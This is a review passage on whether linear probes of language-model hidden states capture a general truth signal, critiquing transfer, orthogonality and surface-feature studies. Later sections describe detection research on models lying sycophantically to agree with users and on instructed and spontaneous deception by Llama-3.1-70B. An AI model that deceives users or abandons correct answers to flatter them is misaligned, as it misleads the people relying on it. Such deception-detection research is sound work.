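*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) examined probes' weights to find out why probes fail to transfer between tasks. Its seven datasets cover general knowledge (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), reading comprehension (SQuAD), biology (BioASQ) and arithmetic (SVAMP and GSM8K). A language model graded the answers. The main results come from the last layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, at the token that ends the answer. Another layer, a neighbouring token and two other models gave similar results.

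Each probe was tested on every dataset, and most did much worse than the probe trained on that dataset. The three general-knowledge probes transferred well to one another's datasets, but there was little transfer to or from the biology and arithmetic datasets. The biology result is hard to explain by differences in skill, because biology questions, like general-knowledge questions, depend largely on recalling facts. Topic or style of answer may matter as much as skill.

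To compare two probes with weights w₁ and w₂, Azizian and colleagues computed the cosine of the angle between them:

cos θ = (w₁·w₂) / (‖w₁‖ ‖w₂‖)

This measure is 1 if the directions are identical and 0 if they are at right angles, or orthogonal. Most pairs scored below 0.5, which the paper calls near-orthogonal. TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which transferred well, scored above 0.7.

"Orthogonal" overstates this. Qwen's hidden states have 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions in that space typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. A cosine of 0.4 would be below the paper's threshold but still indicate that the two probes have a good deal in common.

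Pairs with a higher cosine tended to transfer better, with a correlation of 0.59. The angle accounts for only about a third of the variation in how much performance the probes lost, though Azizian and colleagues treat it as the cause of the failures. It can't explain any of the asymmetry in transfer, because the angle between two directions is the same in either order.

They also fitted sparse probes, replacing the usual penalty on large weights with one that sets most weights to exactly zero. These worked about as well as ordinary probes, and it is easy to see which entries of the hidden state they use. The probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions shared more than 30% of their entries, while most pairs shared less than 15%. This low overlap is weaker evidence for task-specific signals than it looks, because when several entries carry similar information, a sparse probe tends to keep one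 and drop the rest. Two probes can therefore use different entries to detect the same signal.

The paper also suggests that transfer scores are low partly because hidden states from different tasks form separate clusters. In a two-dimensional map of the hidden states, position depended more on the task than on whether the answer was right. But separate clusters can't lower a transfer score by themselves. Shifting every hidden state in a dataset by the same amount changes all its probe scores equally, so their order and the AUROC stay the same. For transfer to fail, the direction that separates right from wrong answers must also differ between tasks.

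### Training on several tasks

If each dataset only adds its own shortcuts to a shared signal, training on several should help. Azizian and colleagues trained probes on six datasets and tested them on the seventh, where they still did substantially worse than a probe trained on that dataset. More complex probes did not close the gap. A system that routed each hidden state among 16 small neural networks only matched the linear probes trained on the same six datasets, even when the researchers tuned its settings on the seventh.

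Another experiment asked whether the right direction for a new task could be built out of the directions for the others. The researchers restricted the new probe to

w = α₁w₁ + α₂w₂ + … + α₆w₆

where w₁ to w₆ are the six existing probes, and used labelled examples from the new task to choose the six α's. The result still fell short of an unrestricted probe. So each task's best direction has a part that the other six can't supply, though this does not exclude a part that they all share.

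Azizian and colleagues also added up the weights of all seven probes. The sum did about as well as a single probe trained on all seven datasets, and both were only slightly worse than the separate probes. They take this as evidence that the seven directions are orthogonal, because overlapping directions would interfere with one another. But the sum of seven copies of one direction would also be a good probe, so the result fits either view. It does show that one direction trained on data from all seven tasks can work nearly as well as a separate direction for each.

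These findings seem to contradict those of Liu and colleagues, whose probes did much better on unseen datasets after training on many datasets instead of one. The results differ partly because of the variety of the training data and partly because of the baselines. Liu and colleagues compared their probes with guessing and with the model's own judgement, whereas Azizian and colleagues compared theirs with a probe trained on the target task. A probe can do better than guessing and the model's own judgement but still do worse than one trained on the target task.

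Azizian and colleagues' figures suggest that a useful part of the signal transfers between tasks, but not dependably. In one experiment, they trained probes on six tasks and chose a cut-off for accepting answers on the seventh, aiming to accept at most 30% of the wrong ones. With a standard method for setting the cut-off, the probes accepted 25% of wrong answers and 56% of right ones on average, whereas a score unrelated to correctness would accept equal shares of both. In the worst fifth of cases, however, the probes accepted at least 47% of wrong answers. A stricter method reduced the average for wrong answers to 9% but accepted only 24% of right ones.

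### Correct answers compared with wrong ones, or with none

*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) reported much smaller cosines than Azizian and colleagues had found. The paper first compared two ways to define a direction.

One way is to start from a question Q with no answer and measure how the hidden state changes when the right answer is added. The other is to compare the right answer with wrong ones:

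standard direction = average of [h(Q, right answer) − h(Q, no answer)]

contrastive direction = average of [h(Q, right answer) − mean of h(Q, wrong answer)]

Suppose that adding any answer shifts the hidden state by p, plus a further c if the answer is right or −c if it is wrong. The standard direction is then p + c, and the contrastive direction is 2c. If p is much larger than c, the standard direction mostly reflects the presence of an answer, which is common to all candidates, so it is of little use for choosing between them.

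Armstrong and colleagues computed both directions from 50 questions in ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and used them to choose answers to other questions. In three small models, the standard direction gave the right answer 26% to 35% of the time and the contrastive direction 45% to 67%, while guessing among four options would give 25%. Yet the standard direction was far more consistent from one question to the next, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 27 to 49 compared with 8 to 10 for the contrastive one, so a direction can be very stable across examples and still have almost nothing to do with correctness.

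Armstrong and colleagues then compared contrastive directions from ARC-Challenge, the biology questions in MMLU, and TruthfulQA. In three of the five models, every cosine similarity between these directions was below 0.16 in absolute value, and the highest in any model was 0.31. They concluded that models represent factual correctness, domain knowledge and truthfulness separately. They may no longer hold this view, since a listing of the paper gives its title as *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*.

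Other results in the paper don't fit that conclusion. In all three models tested, the direction from ARC-Challenge chose answers to the MMLU biology questions better than the direction fitted to those questions. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, the ARC-Challenge direction got 60.7% right and the biology direction got 40.3%. This would be surprising if the two tasks had separate signals. A more likely explanation is that MMLU offered only 10 to 30 labelled examples per subject, too few to estimate a direction well, and estimation errors tend to push cosines towards zero.

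TruthfulQA's low cosines with ARC-Challenge are less likely to result from a shortage of examples, because both directions came from 50 questions. But the low cosines don't necessarily mean that the model has a second kind of correctness. Many TruthfulQA answers are full sentences that are true or false by themselves, so the TruthfulQA direction could still reflect truth. It could equally reflect how the benchmark's writers worded true answers and popular misconceptions.

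The paper also reports a transfer failure that its authors attribute to format. For a set of TriviaQA questions, they used the ARC-Challenge direction to choose among five answers a model had written to each question. The chosen answer was correct 35.3% of the time, slightly less often than the model's default answer (36.0%). Choosing a correct answer whenever there was one would have reached 46.7%. The ARC answers were short phrases, while the model's answers were often whole sentences. If format was the cause, the failure is not evidence that trivia and science have different signals of correctness.

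### Finance, medicine and transport

For *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, Marín (2026) wrote 300 questions, 100 each about finance, medicine and transport. Each had a right and a wrong answer, both a single token long, so the probes could not use length or layout to identify the right one. Each model processed both versions of every question, and the probes had to tell the two apart using the hidden state at the answer.

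Transfer still varied greatly between subjects. At the final layer, probes transferred between finance and medicine with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.96, but to or from transport with only 0.52 to 0.74. This pattern held in all six models with usable results, which came from four families and had 1 to 13 billion parameters. Marín suggests that the finance and medicine questions have a similar structure, built around regulations and numbers.

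His examples suggest another explanation, that a probe could transfer well between finance and medicine by detecting the cautious option rather than correctness. One finance question asks whether a retired client should buy high-yield or treasury bonds, and one medical question asks whether a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner, should take aspirin or acetaminophen. The cautious option is right in both. Many of the other questions in these subjects concern unsuitable investments and dangerous drug combinations, so the cautious option may often be right there too.

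One transport question asks whether to drive or walk to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Other transport questions involve objects too heavy to carry on foot, so driving is again correct. A probe trained on such questions could do well by recognising the word "drive", but that would not help it judge answers about which drug or bond to choose.

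## The view that probes read style and other surface features

Other researchers suspect that probes owe much of their accuracy to surface features, such as a text's length, tone or familiar wording, which can be detected without knowing whether the text is correct. If so, a probe should track whatever prominent feature correlates with the label. It should lose accuracy when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't, and it should fail on new data where those features no longer correlate with the label. Researchers have observed all three effects, though it is often unclear whether surface features caused them.

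### Probes that find the most prominent feature

Early support for this view came from probes trained without labels. In 2023, Farquhar and colleagues examined contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction that gives a claim and its negation opposite scores. They proved that its loss does not favour truth over any other property of the questions. Let h be any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions a banana, with the value 1 or 0. A probe that gives

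p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h

has a loss of exactly zero. The two probabilities add up to one, so the first term of the loss vanishes, and one of them is zero, so the second term vanishes too. This probe would answer "yes" to every question that mentions a banana.

The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can take this form, or that training would lead to it. Farquhar and colleagues tested what training leads to by giving Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews followed by a claim that the review was positive or negative. With ordinary prompts, the unsupervised methods identified the sentiment well. When the researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on sentiment fell to about 50%. Principal component analysis and k-means clustering, two standard methods for finding structure in data, now sorted the prompts by the added word.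 Contrast-consistent search did the same in many of its 50 runs, which differed only in the probe's random starting values.

Stray words like "banana" are rare in real datasets, so the next experiment used a more natural distraction. The prompt said, again at random, that someone called Alice thought the review was positive or negative. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's stated opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's sentence matched the one at the end of the prompt, which would be a pure surface feature. The effect was weaker in a model trained to follow instructions, where the prompt had to repeat Alice's opinion several times to produce a similarly clear result.

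Telling Chinchilla to interpret each TruthfulQA question literally, an instruction a researcher might add without much thought, raised the accuracy of the unsupervised methods, although the questions and answers stayed the same. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) found the same problem in later methods. Every method it tested lost accuracy when the data contained a highly prominent feature other than truth. Even when the prompt asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, the labels from all but one method matched toxicity about as well as, or better than, they matched sexual explicitness.

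These results apply only in part to probes trained with labels. Farquhar and colleagues trained a logistic regression probe on the correct answers as a ceiling for comparison, and it worked well in all their experiments. "Banana" was about as common after positive reviews as after negative ones, so it could not help a labelled probe. A feature can mislead a labelled probe only if it is correlated with the label as well as prominent.

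### How much the wording of an answer gives away

Many datasets contain such features. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) tested how well a classifier could separate correct from incorrect answers using six simple properties of the answer's text: the number of negations, whether the answer began with one, the rate of hedging words, the number of words, average word length, and how varied the vocabulary was. The classifier had no access to the question or to a language model's hidden states.

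On a version of TruthfulQA with 790 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, it reached an AUROC of 0.715 and an accuracy of 69%. The negation features contributed most, and without them the AUROC fell to 0.592. TruthfulQA asks about popular misconceptions, so the right answer is often a denial.

This may help explain why the probe that Liu and colleagues trained on TruthfulQA barely beat guessing on other datasets. If the probe had learned to recognise denials and hedges, that would have helped it little elsewhere. But on TruthfulQA it was 13 percentage points more accurate than predictions based on the six features, so those features are unlikely to account for all of its success, although the two results come from somewhat different versions of the benchmark.

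The problem is much worse in HaluEval QA, a benchmark of accurate and invented answers, where the six features reached an AUROC of 0.973. The invented answers average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3. On this benchmark, a probe with a seemingly excellent AUROC of 0.95 would do worse than a classifier that uses only those six features. HaluBench, a later benchmark, copies about two thirds of its test examples word for word from HaluEval QA, so it contains the same shortcut. On MedHallu, a set of medical answers, the six features reached 0.821, and length alone reached 0.710. On PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning, the six features reached only 0.509, which is close to chance.

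A clue in a text does not prove that a probe uses it, but probes learn very quickly on datasets whose wording reveals the label. Wu and Wei trained their all-layer probe on the 14 public safety datasets whose labels a simple word count can predict. With only 32 labelled examples, it reached an AUROC of at least 0.90 on half of them. With the same number of examples from their own minimal pairs of true and false statements, the same kind of probe was close to chance.

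Namjoo and colleagues also reduce the difference in style between correct and incorrect answers by repeatedly deleting the question whose two answers contribute most to it. They stop when the six features barely predict which answer is correct. For TruthfulQA, this leaves 476 questions, on which the features have an AUROC of 0.528. A probe that detects correctness should do about as well on those questions as on the full set, while one that relies on negation or length should do noticeably worse.

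### Changing the wording but keeping the meaning

A more direct test is to alter the surface of the text and see whether true and false statements still separate. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* for ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They added one to five typos, added stray punctuation every 5 to 25 characters, translated statements into French and Spanish, and rearranged sentences to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars* ("Much to learn, you still have"). They also negated statements, which reverses their truth value.

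They used perplexity to measure how far each altered dataset was from the text a model had trained on. For a text of N tokens, it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log P(token | earlier tokens) )

Perplexity is higher for text that is less familiar to the model. A model that gave every token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. Most developers don't publish their training data, so researchers have to use perplexity instead of checking the data directly. For OLMo, whose training data are public, Haller and colleagues found that versions of the statements with higher perplexity tended to contain rarer sequences of words (a correlation of −0.69).

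They both trained and tested each probe on altered text. A probe trained on clean text might fail on text with typos because it had learned a slightly wrong direction. If a probe trained on text with typos also does badly on such text, the more likely explanation is that the hidden states no longer separate true from false as well.

A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple statements about cities, animals and other topics, but its AUROC fell steadily as perplexity rose. The AUROC of a small neural network used in place of the linear probe fell at almost the same rate. The AUROC of P(True), which asks the model whether the statement is correct, fell faster. The AUROC of linear probes also fell on TruthfulQA and on two sets of exam-style questions, OpenBookQA and MMLU, with the steepest decline on MMLU.

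Haller and colleagues summarise each decline by the slope of a line fitted to AUROC against perplexity. The slopes are hard to convert into points of AUROC because their units are unclear. The paper calls them standardised, but some reach −3 or −5, and a fully standardised slope with a single predictor is a correlation, which cannot go below −1. The slopes still allow rough comparisons. For linear probes on the simple statements, the slope was −0.46 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and −0.98 for the 70-billion-parameter one. The larger model also had the steeper slope on the other three datasets. Larger models generally give better probes on clean text, but these steeper slopes suggest that the advantage may not carry over to messy text.

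Gemma-3 seems to be an exception, with slopes close to zero, but this may be because the probes never worked on it. For linear probes, seven of the eight Gemma slopes were 0.00 with an error of 0.00. A probe that never worked would give the same result, while typos or translation would probably have at least some effect on a working one. Haller and colleagues left the smallest Llama out of their comparison of model sizes for a similar reason, since its AUROC started at 0.59 and had little room to fall.

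On the MMLU questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly in a normal test, the scores were higher than on the full set but fell at least as steeply. A lack of factual knowledge therefore can't explain the decline. A model can answer a question correctly and still represent the answer's truth less clearly when the wording is odd.

This is good evidence that the truth signal depends on familiar text. It is weaker evidence that the signal consists of surface features, because the model may have trouble processing the altered text. Inserting punctuation every five characters splits most words, and a typo can turn one name into another. P(True) also declined, as one would expect if the model could no longer interpret the statement. The results by subject fit this explanation too. Of the 57 MMLU subjects, the five with the steepest slopes were medicine, law and three kinds of history,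 which also had the longest questions. In these subjects, the model has to interpret a long damaged passage before it can judge the answer.

Two of the alterations don't fit the pattern. Translation reduced AUROC sharply without raising perplexity, so unfamiliar text can't be the whole explanation. Negation had almost no effect on probes trained and tested on negated statements. But a probe that relied on which words usually go together might also be unaffected, because it could learn the association in reverse.

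### A probe that failed on new cooking questions

*Disposition Distillation at Small Scale* (Sadasivan, 2026) makes the boldest claim for this view. It tried to give small language models better habits, such as checking their work and admitting uncertainty. Training them on examples of good behaviour damaged their answers, and so did most attempts to weaken selected attention heads. The last approach left the model unchanged and used a linear probe to read the hidden state at the end of each answer. If the probe predicted that the answer was likely to be wrong, the system would add a hedge at the start.

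The main model was Gemma 4 E2B, which has about 2.3 billion effective parameters, and the questions were about French cooking. For each question, another language model, DeepSeek V3.2, wrote a checklist of three to five facts that a good answer should contain. An answer counted as correct if it included at least half of them. DeepSeek also judged whether each answer sounded assertive or hedged. Before any intervention, 100 answers were distributed as follows.

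| | Assertive | Hedged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 53 | 5 | 58 |
| Wrong | 38 | 4 | 42 |

Sadasivan summarises such a table by the assertion asymmetry, which is the rate of confident assertion on wrong answers minus the rate on correct ones. Here it is

38/42 − 53/58 = 0.905 − 0.914 = −0.009

A well-calibrated model would assert less often when wrong than when right, so a more negative difference is better. Gemma's tone barely differed between right and wrong answers. Sadasivan concludes that the tone carries no information about correctness, but the table has only nine hedged answers, too few to support that conclusion. The standard error of the difference is about 0.06, so the true difference could plausibly be between −0.12 and 0.11.

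The probe was a logistic regression on the last layer's hidden state at the final token of the answer. Its targets were an asymmetry of −0.15 or lower and an AUROC of at least 0.63. Sadasivan trained it on the 100 answers and first tested it by five-fold cross-validation, where it met both targets with an asymmetry of −0.341 and an AUROC of 0.683.

DeepSeek then wrote 193 new questions and checklists, and Gemma answered the questions. On these, the probe's AUROC was 0.516, almost exactly chance, and its asymmetry was −0.043. A weaker penalty on large weights gave slightly worse results (0.509 and +0.008). The drop from 0.683 is more than twice its standard error of about 0.07, so it is unlikely to be random variation alone.

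In one of three attempts to fix the probe, Sadasivan averaged the last four layers' hidden states and trained a single probe on the mean, in case the last layer alone was a poor choice. This raised the AUROC on the new questions to 0.557 and moved the asymmetry from −0.043 to −0.130, but both still missed their targets.

Sadasivan also tried probes that predict qualities other than checklist correctness. DeepSeek had scored each answer from 1 to 5 on five such qualities, and Sadasivan counted a score of 4 or 5 as positive. None of these probes did well on the new questions.

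| Quality | Positive answers, first 100 | Positive answers, new 193 | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 49 | 101 | 0.533 | 0.480 |
| Appropriate hedging | 79 | 123 | 0.599 | 0.515 |
| Explains as a teacher would | 81 | 147 | 0.481 | 0.439 |
| Checks its own work | 26 | 76 | 0.594 | 0.518 |
| Completeness | 47 | 130 | 0.510 | 0.442 |

Finally, Sadasivan repeated the original test with SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, a model from a different family. The model got 56 of the first 100 questions right but only 9 of the 193 new ones. The probe's AUROC on the new questions was 0.519. Its asymmetry of −0.188 would pass, but Sadasivan rightly dismisses this figure. With only nine correct answers, each one shifts their assertion rate by 11 percentage points.

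### The "stylistic closure" explanation

Sadasivan argues that, in models of this size, the hidden state at the end of an answer represents "stylistic closure" rather than whether the content is true. This state amounts to "I have finished producing a verbose confident answer about cooking". Correct and wrong answers both end that way, so a linear probe can't separate them. Sadasivan compared five correct answers with five wrong ones and found the same openings, structure and confident tone in both groups. On this account, the small improvement from averaging four layers came from a weak correlate of style rather than a correctness signal.

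This explanation doesn't easily account for the probe's success in cross-validation. If the final hidden state contained only what correct and wrong answers share, the probe should have scored about 0.5 on the first 100 answers too. The claim about averaging has a similar problem. A feature of style can improve a correctness probe only if it differs between correct and wrong answers, but the ten answers Sadasivan compared were supposed to show that style doesn't differ. Both claims could be true if the differences were too subtle to notice in ten answers, but the study reports no test of whether length, formatting or word choice predicted correctness or the probe's scores.

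The improvement from averaging is also too small to interpret. For a probe with no signal, tested on m correct and n wrong answers, the standard error of the AUROC is

√[ (m + n + 1) / (12mn) ]

With 55 correct and 138 wrong answers, the standard error is about 0.046, so a 95% interval around 0.557 runs from about 0.47 to 0.65. This range includes both 0.5 and the target of 0.63, so the averaged layers may have contained anything from nothing useful to enough information to pass. The result for the last layer alone is more informative, since the interval around 0.516 ends at about 0.61, below the target.

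The change in asymmetry, from −0.043 to −0.130, adds little, though it looks more impressive. The asymmetry depends on the cut-off below which the system hedges, and Sadasivan reports the best value found on the test questions, which makes any probe look better than it is. If scores for correct and wrong answers are normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.557 corresponds to a best asymmetry of about −0.08. The remaining difference from −0.130 could easily be due to chance in a test set of this size.

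The same caution applies to the table of five qualities. Three of the AUROCs on new questions are below 0.5, and Sadasivan takes this as a sign that the probes were using topic or length, whose relation to the label had reversed. But the lowest, 0.439, is only about 1.2 standard errors below chance, and probes with no signal would fall below 0.5 about half the time. Most of these probes had also done poorly in cross-validation, so they had shown little signal even before they were tested on new questions. The repeat with SmolLM2 is even less informative, because it has only nine correct answers and the standard error is about 0.10. Its AUROC of 0.519 is compatible with anything from a reversed relation to a fairly good probe.

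The two sets of questions probably also differed in more than their wording, although Sadasivan describes them as coming from the same distribution. The share of correct answers fell from 58% to 28.5% for Gemma and from 56% to under 5% for SmolLM2. Since two unrelated models both did so much worse, the new questions or their checklists were probably harder. A lower share of correct answers wouldn't reduce AUROC by itself, but answers may fail for different reasons on the two sets.

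The separate scores for factual accuracy suggest that the checklists are the explanation. By that measure, Gemma did slightly better on the new questions, with 52% of its answers counted as accurate, up from 49%. So its answers may have been as accurate as before but included fewer of the particular facts on DeepSeek's checklists. In that case, "correct" meant something different in the test from what it had meant in training. On the first 100 answers, the probe scored 0.683 for the checklist and only 0.533 for factual accuracy, so whatever the probe had found was more closely related to covering the checklist than to being accurate.

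Another possible explanation for the failure is that 100 labelled answers were too few. The label law that Wu and Wei fitted to Qwen2.5 gives a rough idea of what to expect. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the lowest error a probe can reach is

0.15 × 2^(−0.22) ≈ 0.129

and with 100 labels the expected error is

0.129 + (0.5 − 0.129) × 3,400 / (3,400 + 100√2) ≈ 0.485

With 100 training examples, the probe's AUROC is 0.515, even though the same probe would reach about 0.87 with enough labels. A probe trained on 100 examples could therefore score near chance even if the hidden states contain a clear signal.

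The close match with Sadasivan's 0.516 is a coincidence. Wu and Wei fitted the law using short true and false statements, base models not trained to follow instructions, and a probe that reads every layer at every token. Their simpler probe, which reads one layer at one token as Sadasivan's does, learns faster, and its law gives an AUROC of about 0.63 for Qwen2.5 and between 0.55 and 0.58 for the base versions of Gemma 4. Wu and Wei also found that probes on instruction-trained models, like Sadasivan's, need far fewer labels. But it is probably harder to detect whether a long answer covers a checklist than whether a one-line statement is true. A shortage of labels is therefore a serious possibility, but the calculation can't establish it.

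The choice of token may also have hurt performance. Orgad and colleagues' probes usually did best on the words that state the answer rather than on the last token. In a long essay on how to rescue a sauce, the facts on the checklist are scattered through the text, and the final token may be a poor place to look for them. Averaging the last four layers would not fix that, and it would not help if the signal is clearest in earlier layers.

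This does not explain why the probe did so well in cross-validation, with only 80 labelled answers to learn from in each round. If 100 labels are too few to find a correctness signal, the probe must have found something easier. Wu and Wei's results on public safety datasets show how quickly a probe can pick up a feature that is obvious from the words. Here that feature could have been the length of the answer, the kind of dish or technique, or the difficulty of the question, and only length is a feature of style. The probe probably relied on a shortcut that did not work on the new questions, and this is the study's best support for the sceptical view. Sadasivan has published the answers, labels and hidden states, so other researchers could check whether length or topic accounts for the score of 0.683.

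## Whether failed transfer rules out a general signal

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that a probe trained on task A can fail on task B even when the model has a truth signal that both tasks share. Much of the case against a general truth direction relies on inferring from such failures that no shared signal exists. Fitting a probe to A gives one direction that separates A's examples, but in a space of thousands of dimensions many directions do that. The chosen one may combine a general signal with something specific to A that lowers the scores on B, so training on A alone can miss the general direction.

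They also reject the opposite inference, because a model with a general direction may also have directions that work for only one kind of truth. They hypothesize that directions of every degree of generality coexist. Almost any pattern of transfer would fit this hypothesis, so its value depends on whether they can find the directions it describes.

### Two kinds of lying that probes missed

Ying and colleagues wrote true and false statements of four kinds: definitional (how many sides a triangle has), empirical (how many chromosomes humans have), logical ("99 < 100") and fictional ("Peter Pan can fly"). For a fifth kind, ethical truth, they adapted an existing dataset in which the model judges whether an action is wrong.

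They added two datasets about lying. For the one on sycophantic lying, they asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct science and mathematics questions, then asked again after an expert user had favoured a particular answer. They counted it as a lie when the model dropped its original answer for the user's, which happened 8.5% of the time. Each lie is paired with an honest answer to the same question, with the same user biography, where the user favours the model's original answer and the model keeps it. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't tell them apart by detecting agreement.

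The other dataset, expectation-inverted lying, puts ordinary true and false statements after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest person. A true statement breaks that instruction, so true statements count as lies.

Probes trained and tested on the same domain scored above 0.95 AUROC. Probes trained on any of the five truth types also transferred well to the other four, though Ying and colleagues had chosen the layer and fitting method partly for good transfer among those types. On sycophantic and inverted lying, these probes scored only about 0.55. Probes trained on inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the five truth types. Yet one probe trained on all the domains together did about as well on each domain as the best single-domain probe. The researchers conclude that a general direction exists and that training on a single domain fails to find it.

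The 0.28 is evidence of a shared signal, because reversing the probe's scores would give 0.72 on the ordinary statements. A probe trained on inverted lying may have partly learned literal truth with the labels reversed. If so, transfer in the other direction should also fall well below 0.5, but it stayed near chance.

### Different weights, similar scores

The other argument against a general signal is that Azizian and colleagues found probes for different tasks to be nearly orthogonal. Ying and colleagues argue that ordinary cosine similarity is the wrong measure because it counts every dimension equally. Their hidden states have 8,192 dimensions, but the data vary along fewer than 100. A probe's weights along the other directions hardly affect its scores, so two probes can differ there and still rank examples similarly.

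They use the Mahalanobis cosine instead. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the test data, which records how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together. Then

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_A·Σw_B) / √[(w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B)]

Take two probes in two dimensions, w_A = (1, 3) and w_B = (1, −3). Their plain cosine is

(1 − 9) / 10 = −0.8

which makes them look almost opposite. But suppose that the test data have a variance of 100 on the first axis and 0.1 on the second, and that the axes are uncorrelated. The Mahalanobis cosine is then

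(100 × 1 − 0.1 × 9) / (100 × 1 + 0.1 × 9) = 99.1 / 100.9 ≈ 0.98

The probes disagree only about the second coordinate, which barely varies.

Ying and colleagues compared each probe with the probe trained on the test domain. A linear fit on the Mahalanobis cosine between the two explained 98% of the variance in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the plain cosine.

This is less surprising than it looks. The formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores across the test examples. If B's own probe separates B almost perfectly, any probe whose scores closely follow that probe's scores must separate B well too. In a follow-up, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, work this out exactly. If scores are normally distributed and the class averages are s standard deviations apart, AUROC is again Φ(s/√2). If the classes are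 also equally common and a linear probe can separate them very well,

cos_Σ ≈ s / √(4 + s²)

Both curves flatten at the ends, and the flattening nearly cancels when one is plotted against the other. A cosine of 0 gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a cosine of 0.5 gives about 0.79. The relation held with an R² of at least 0.93 in all eight settings tested, including gender classification and ordinary language benchmarks, so it is not specific to truth. It was weaker for difference-of-means probes, with an R² of 0.79.

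Computing the Mahalanobis cosine also requires labelled examples from the new task, and anyone who has those can test the probe directly. The measure is mainly useful here for correcting the argument from geometry, since a plain cosine near zero between two probes doesn't show that their tasks have separate signals. A low Mahalanobis cosine, as between the factual and sycophancy probes, shows that the probes score the test data differently, but a shared direction that neither probe found could still exist.

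### Why transfer can work in only one direction

Unlike the plain cosine, the Mahalanobis cosine depends on the test data, so it can differ between the two directions of transfer.

Suppose that the variances of 100 and 0.1 in the example belong to dataset B, and that dataset A has variances of 100 and 10. Testing A's probe on B gives a cosine of 0.98, as before. Testing B's probe on A gives

(100 − 90) / (100 + 90) ≈ 0.05

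If each probe is the best one for its own dataset, the formulas above give A's probe an AUROC close to 1.0 on B, and B's probe only about 0.53 on A. B's data hardly varies along the second axis, so the probe's weight of −3 on that axis has little effect on B. On A, that weight nearly cancels the useful part of the score. More generally, a narrow training set leaves some weights almost undetermined, and those weights affect the scores much more on a more varied test set.

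Such asymmetry also occurs for a signal other than correctness. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict how many tokens a model had left to write. They used three models with seven or eight billion parameters, five datasets of ordinary questions, and two synthetic tasks in which the model counted up or down. They considered transfer successful if the probe's average error was lower than the error from always guessing the new dataset's median.

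| Training data | Test data | Successful transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | Any other dataset | 29 of 44 |
| Counting | Any other dataset | 2 of 28 |
| Ordinary questions | Counting | 10 of 18 |
| Counting | Ordinary questions | 0 of 22 |

Their explanation resembles the two-dimensional example. In the counting tasks, one number in the prompt fixes the length, so the probe can use any direction that tracks that number. Ordinary questions require a direction that works for many kinds of prompt. The counting sets were also small, with 301 training examples each, but size can't fully explain the failed transfer, because a probe trained on at most 800 long reasoning problems beat the median on both counting tasks in Llama-3.1-8B.

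Average error may exaggerate the asymmetry because it penalises a probe that orders positions correctly but predicts lengths on the wrong scale, whereas AUROC would be unaffected by the scale. Still, the result suggests that asymmetric transfer between correctness datasets, such as the unexplained asymmetry between TriviaQA and Math in Orgad and colleagues' study, need not reflect anything special about how models represent truth.

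The study also shows that length information is easily available for a correctness probe to use. In every combination of model and dataset tested, a linear probe predicted the full answer's length before the model began writing it. On GSM8K, the probe's error for Llama was 42 tokens, compared with 59 for guessing the median length and 50.5 for a regression on the prompt's length and words. In Qwen3-4B, the estimate of the remaining length rose by an average of 73 tokens when the model wrote "Wait", a word that often follows a mistake.

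*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) gives an example more closely related to truth. Some prompts ordered Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to deceive a user (instructed deception), and others only gave it a reason to (spontaneous deception). Probes trained on spontaneous deception scored 0.999 on instructed deception, while probes trained on instructed deception scored 0.918 on spontaneous deception. Part of the gap exists because spontaneous deception is harder to detect, since even probes trained on it scored only 0.981 on it. The rest is consistent with the idea that an easy training set produces a narrow probe, because an explicit order to lie gives the probe an obvious cue that is missing from spontaneous deception.

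Luikham also pushed the model's hidden states along each direction. Directions from instructed deception generally changed the model's behaviour more, even though they were worse for detecting deception.

### Erasing a signal

To show that general and specific directions coexist, Ying and colleagues used two methods of concept erasure. They removed some directions from the hidden states and checked what probes could still find.

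Iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, comes from Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*. It trains a linear classifier, deletes the component of every hidden state along the classifier's direction w, and repeats the process on what remains:

h′ = h − w (w·h) / (w·w)

Each new direction is at right angles to all the earlier ones. In a test on word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated words from female-associated ones fell from 100% to 49.3% after 35 rounds. A small neural network still reached 85%, so the method removes only what a linear classifier can use.

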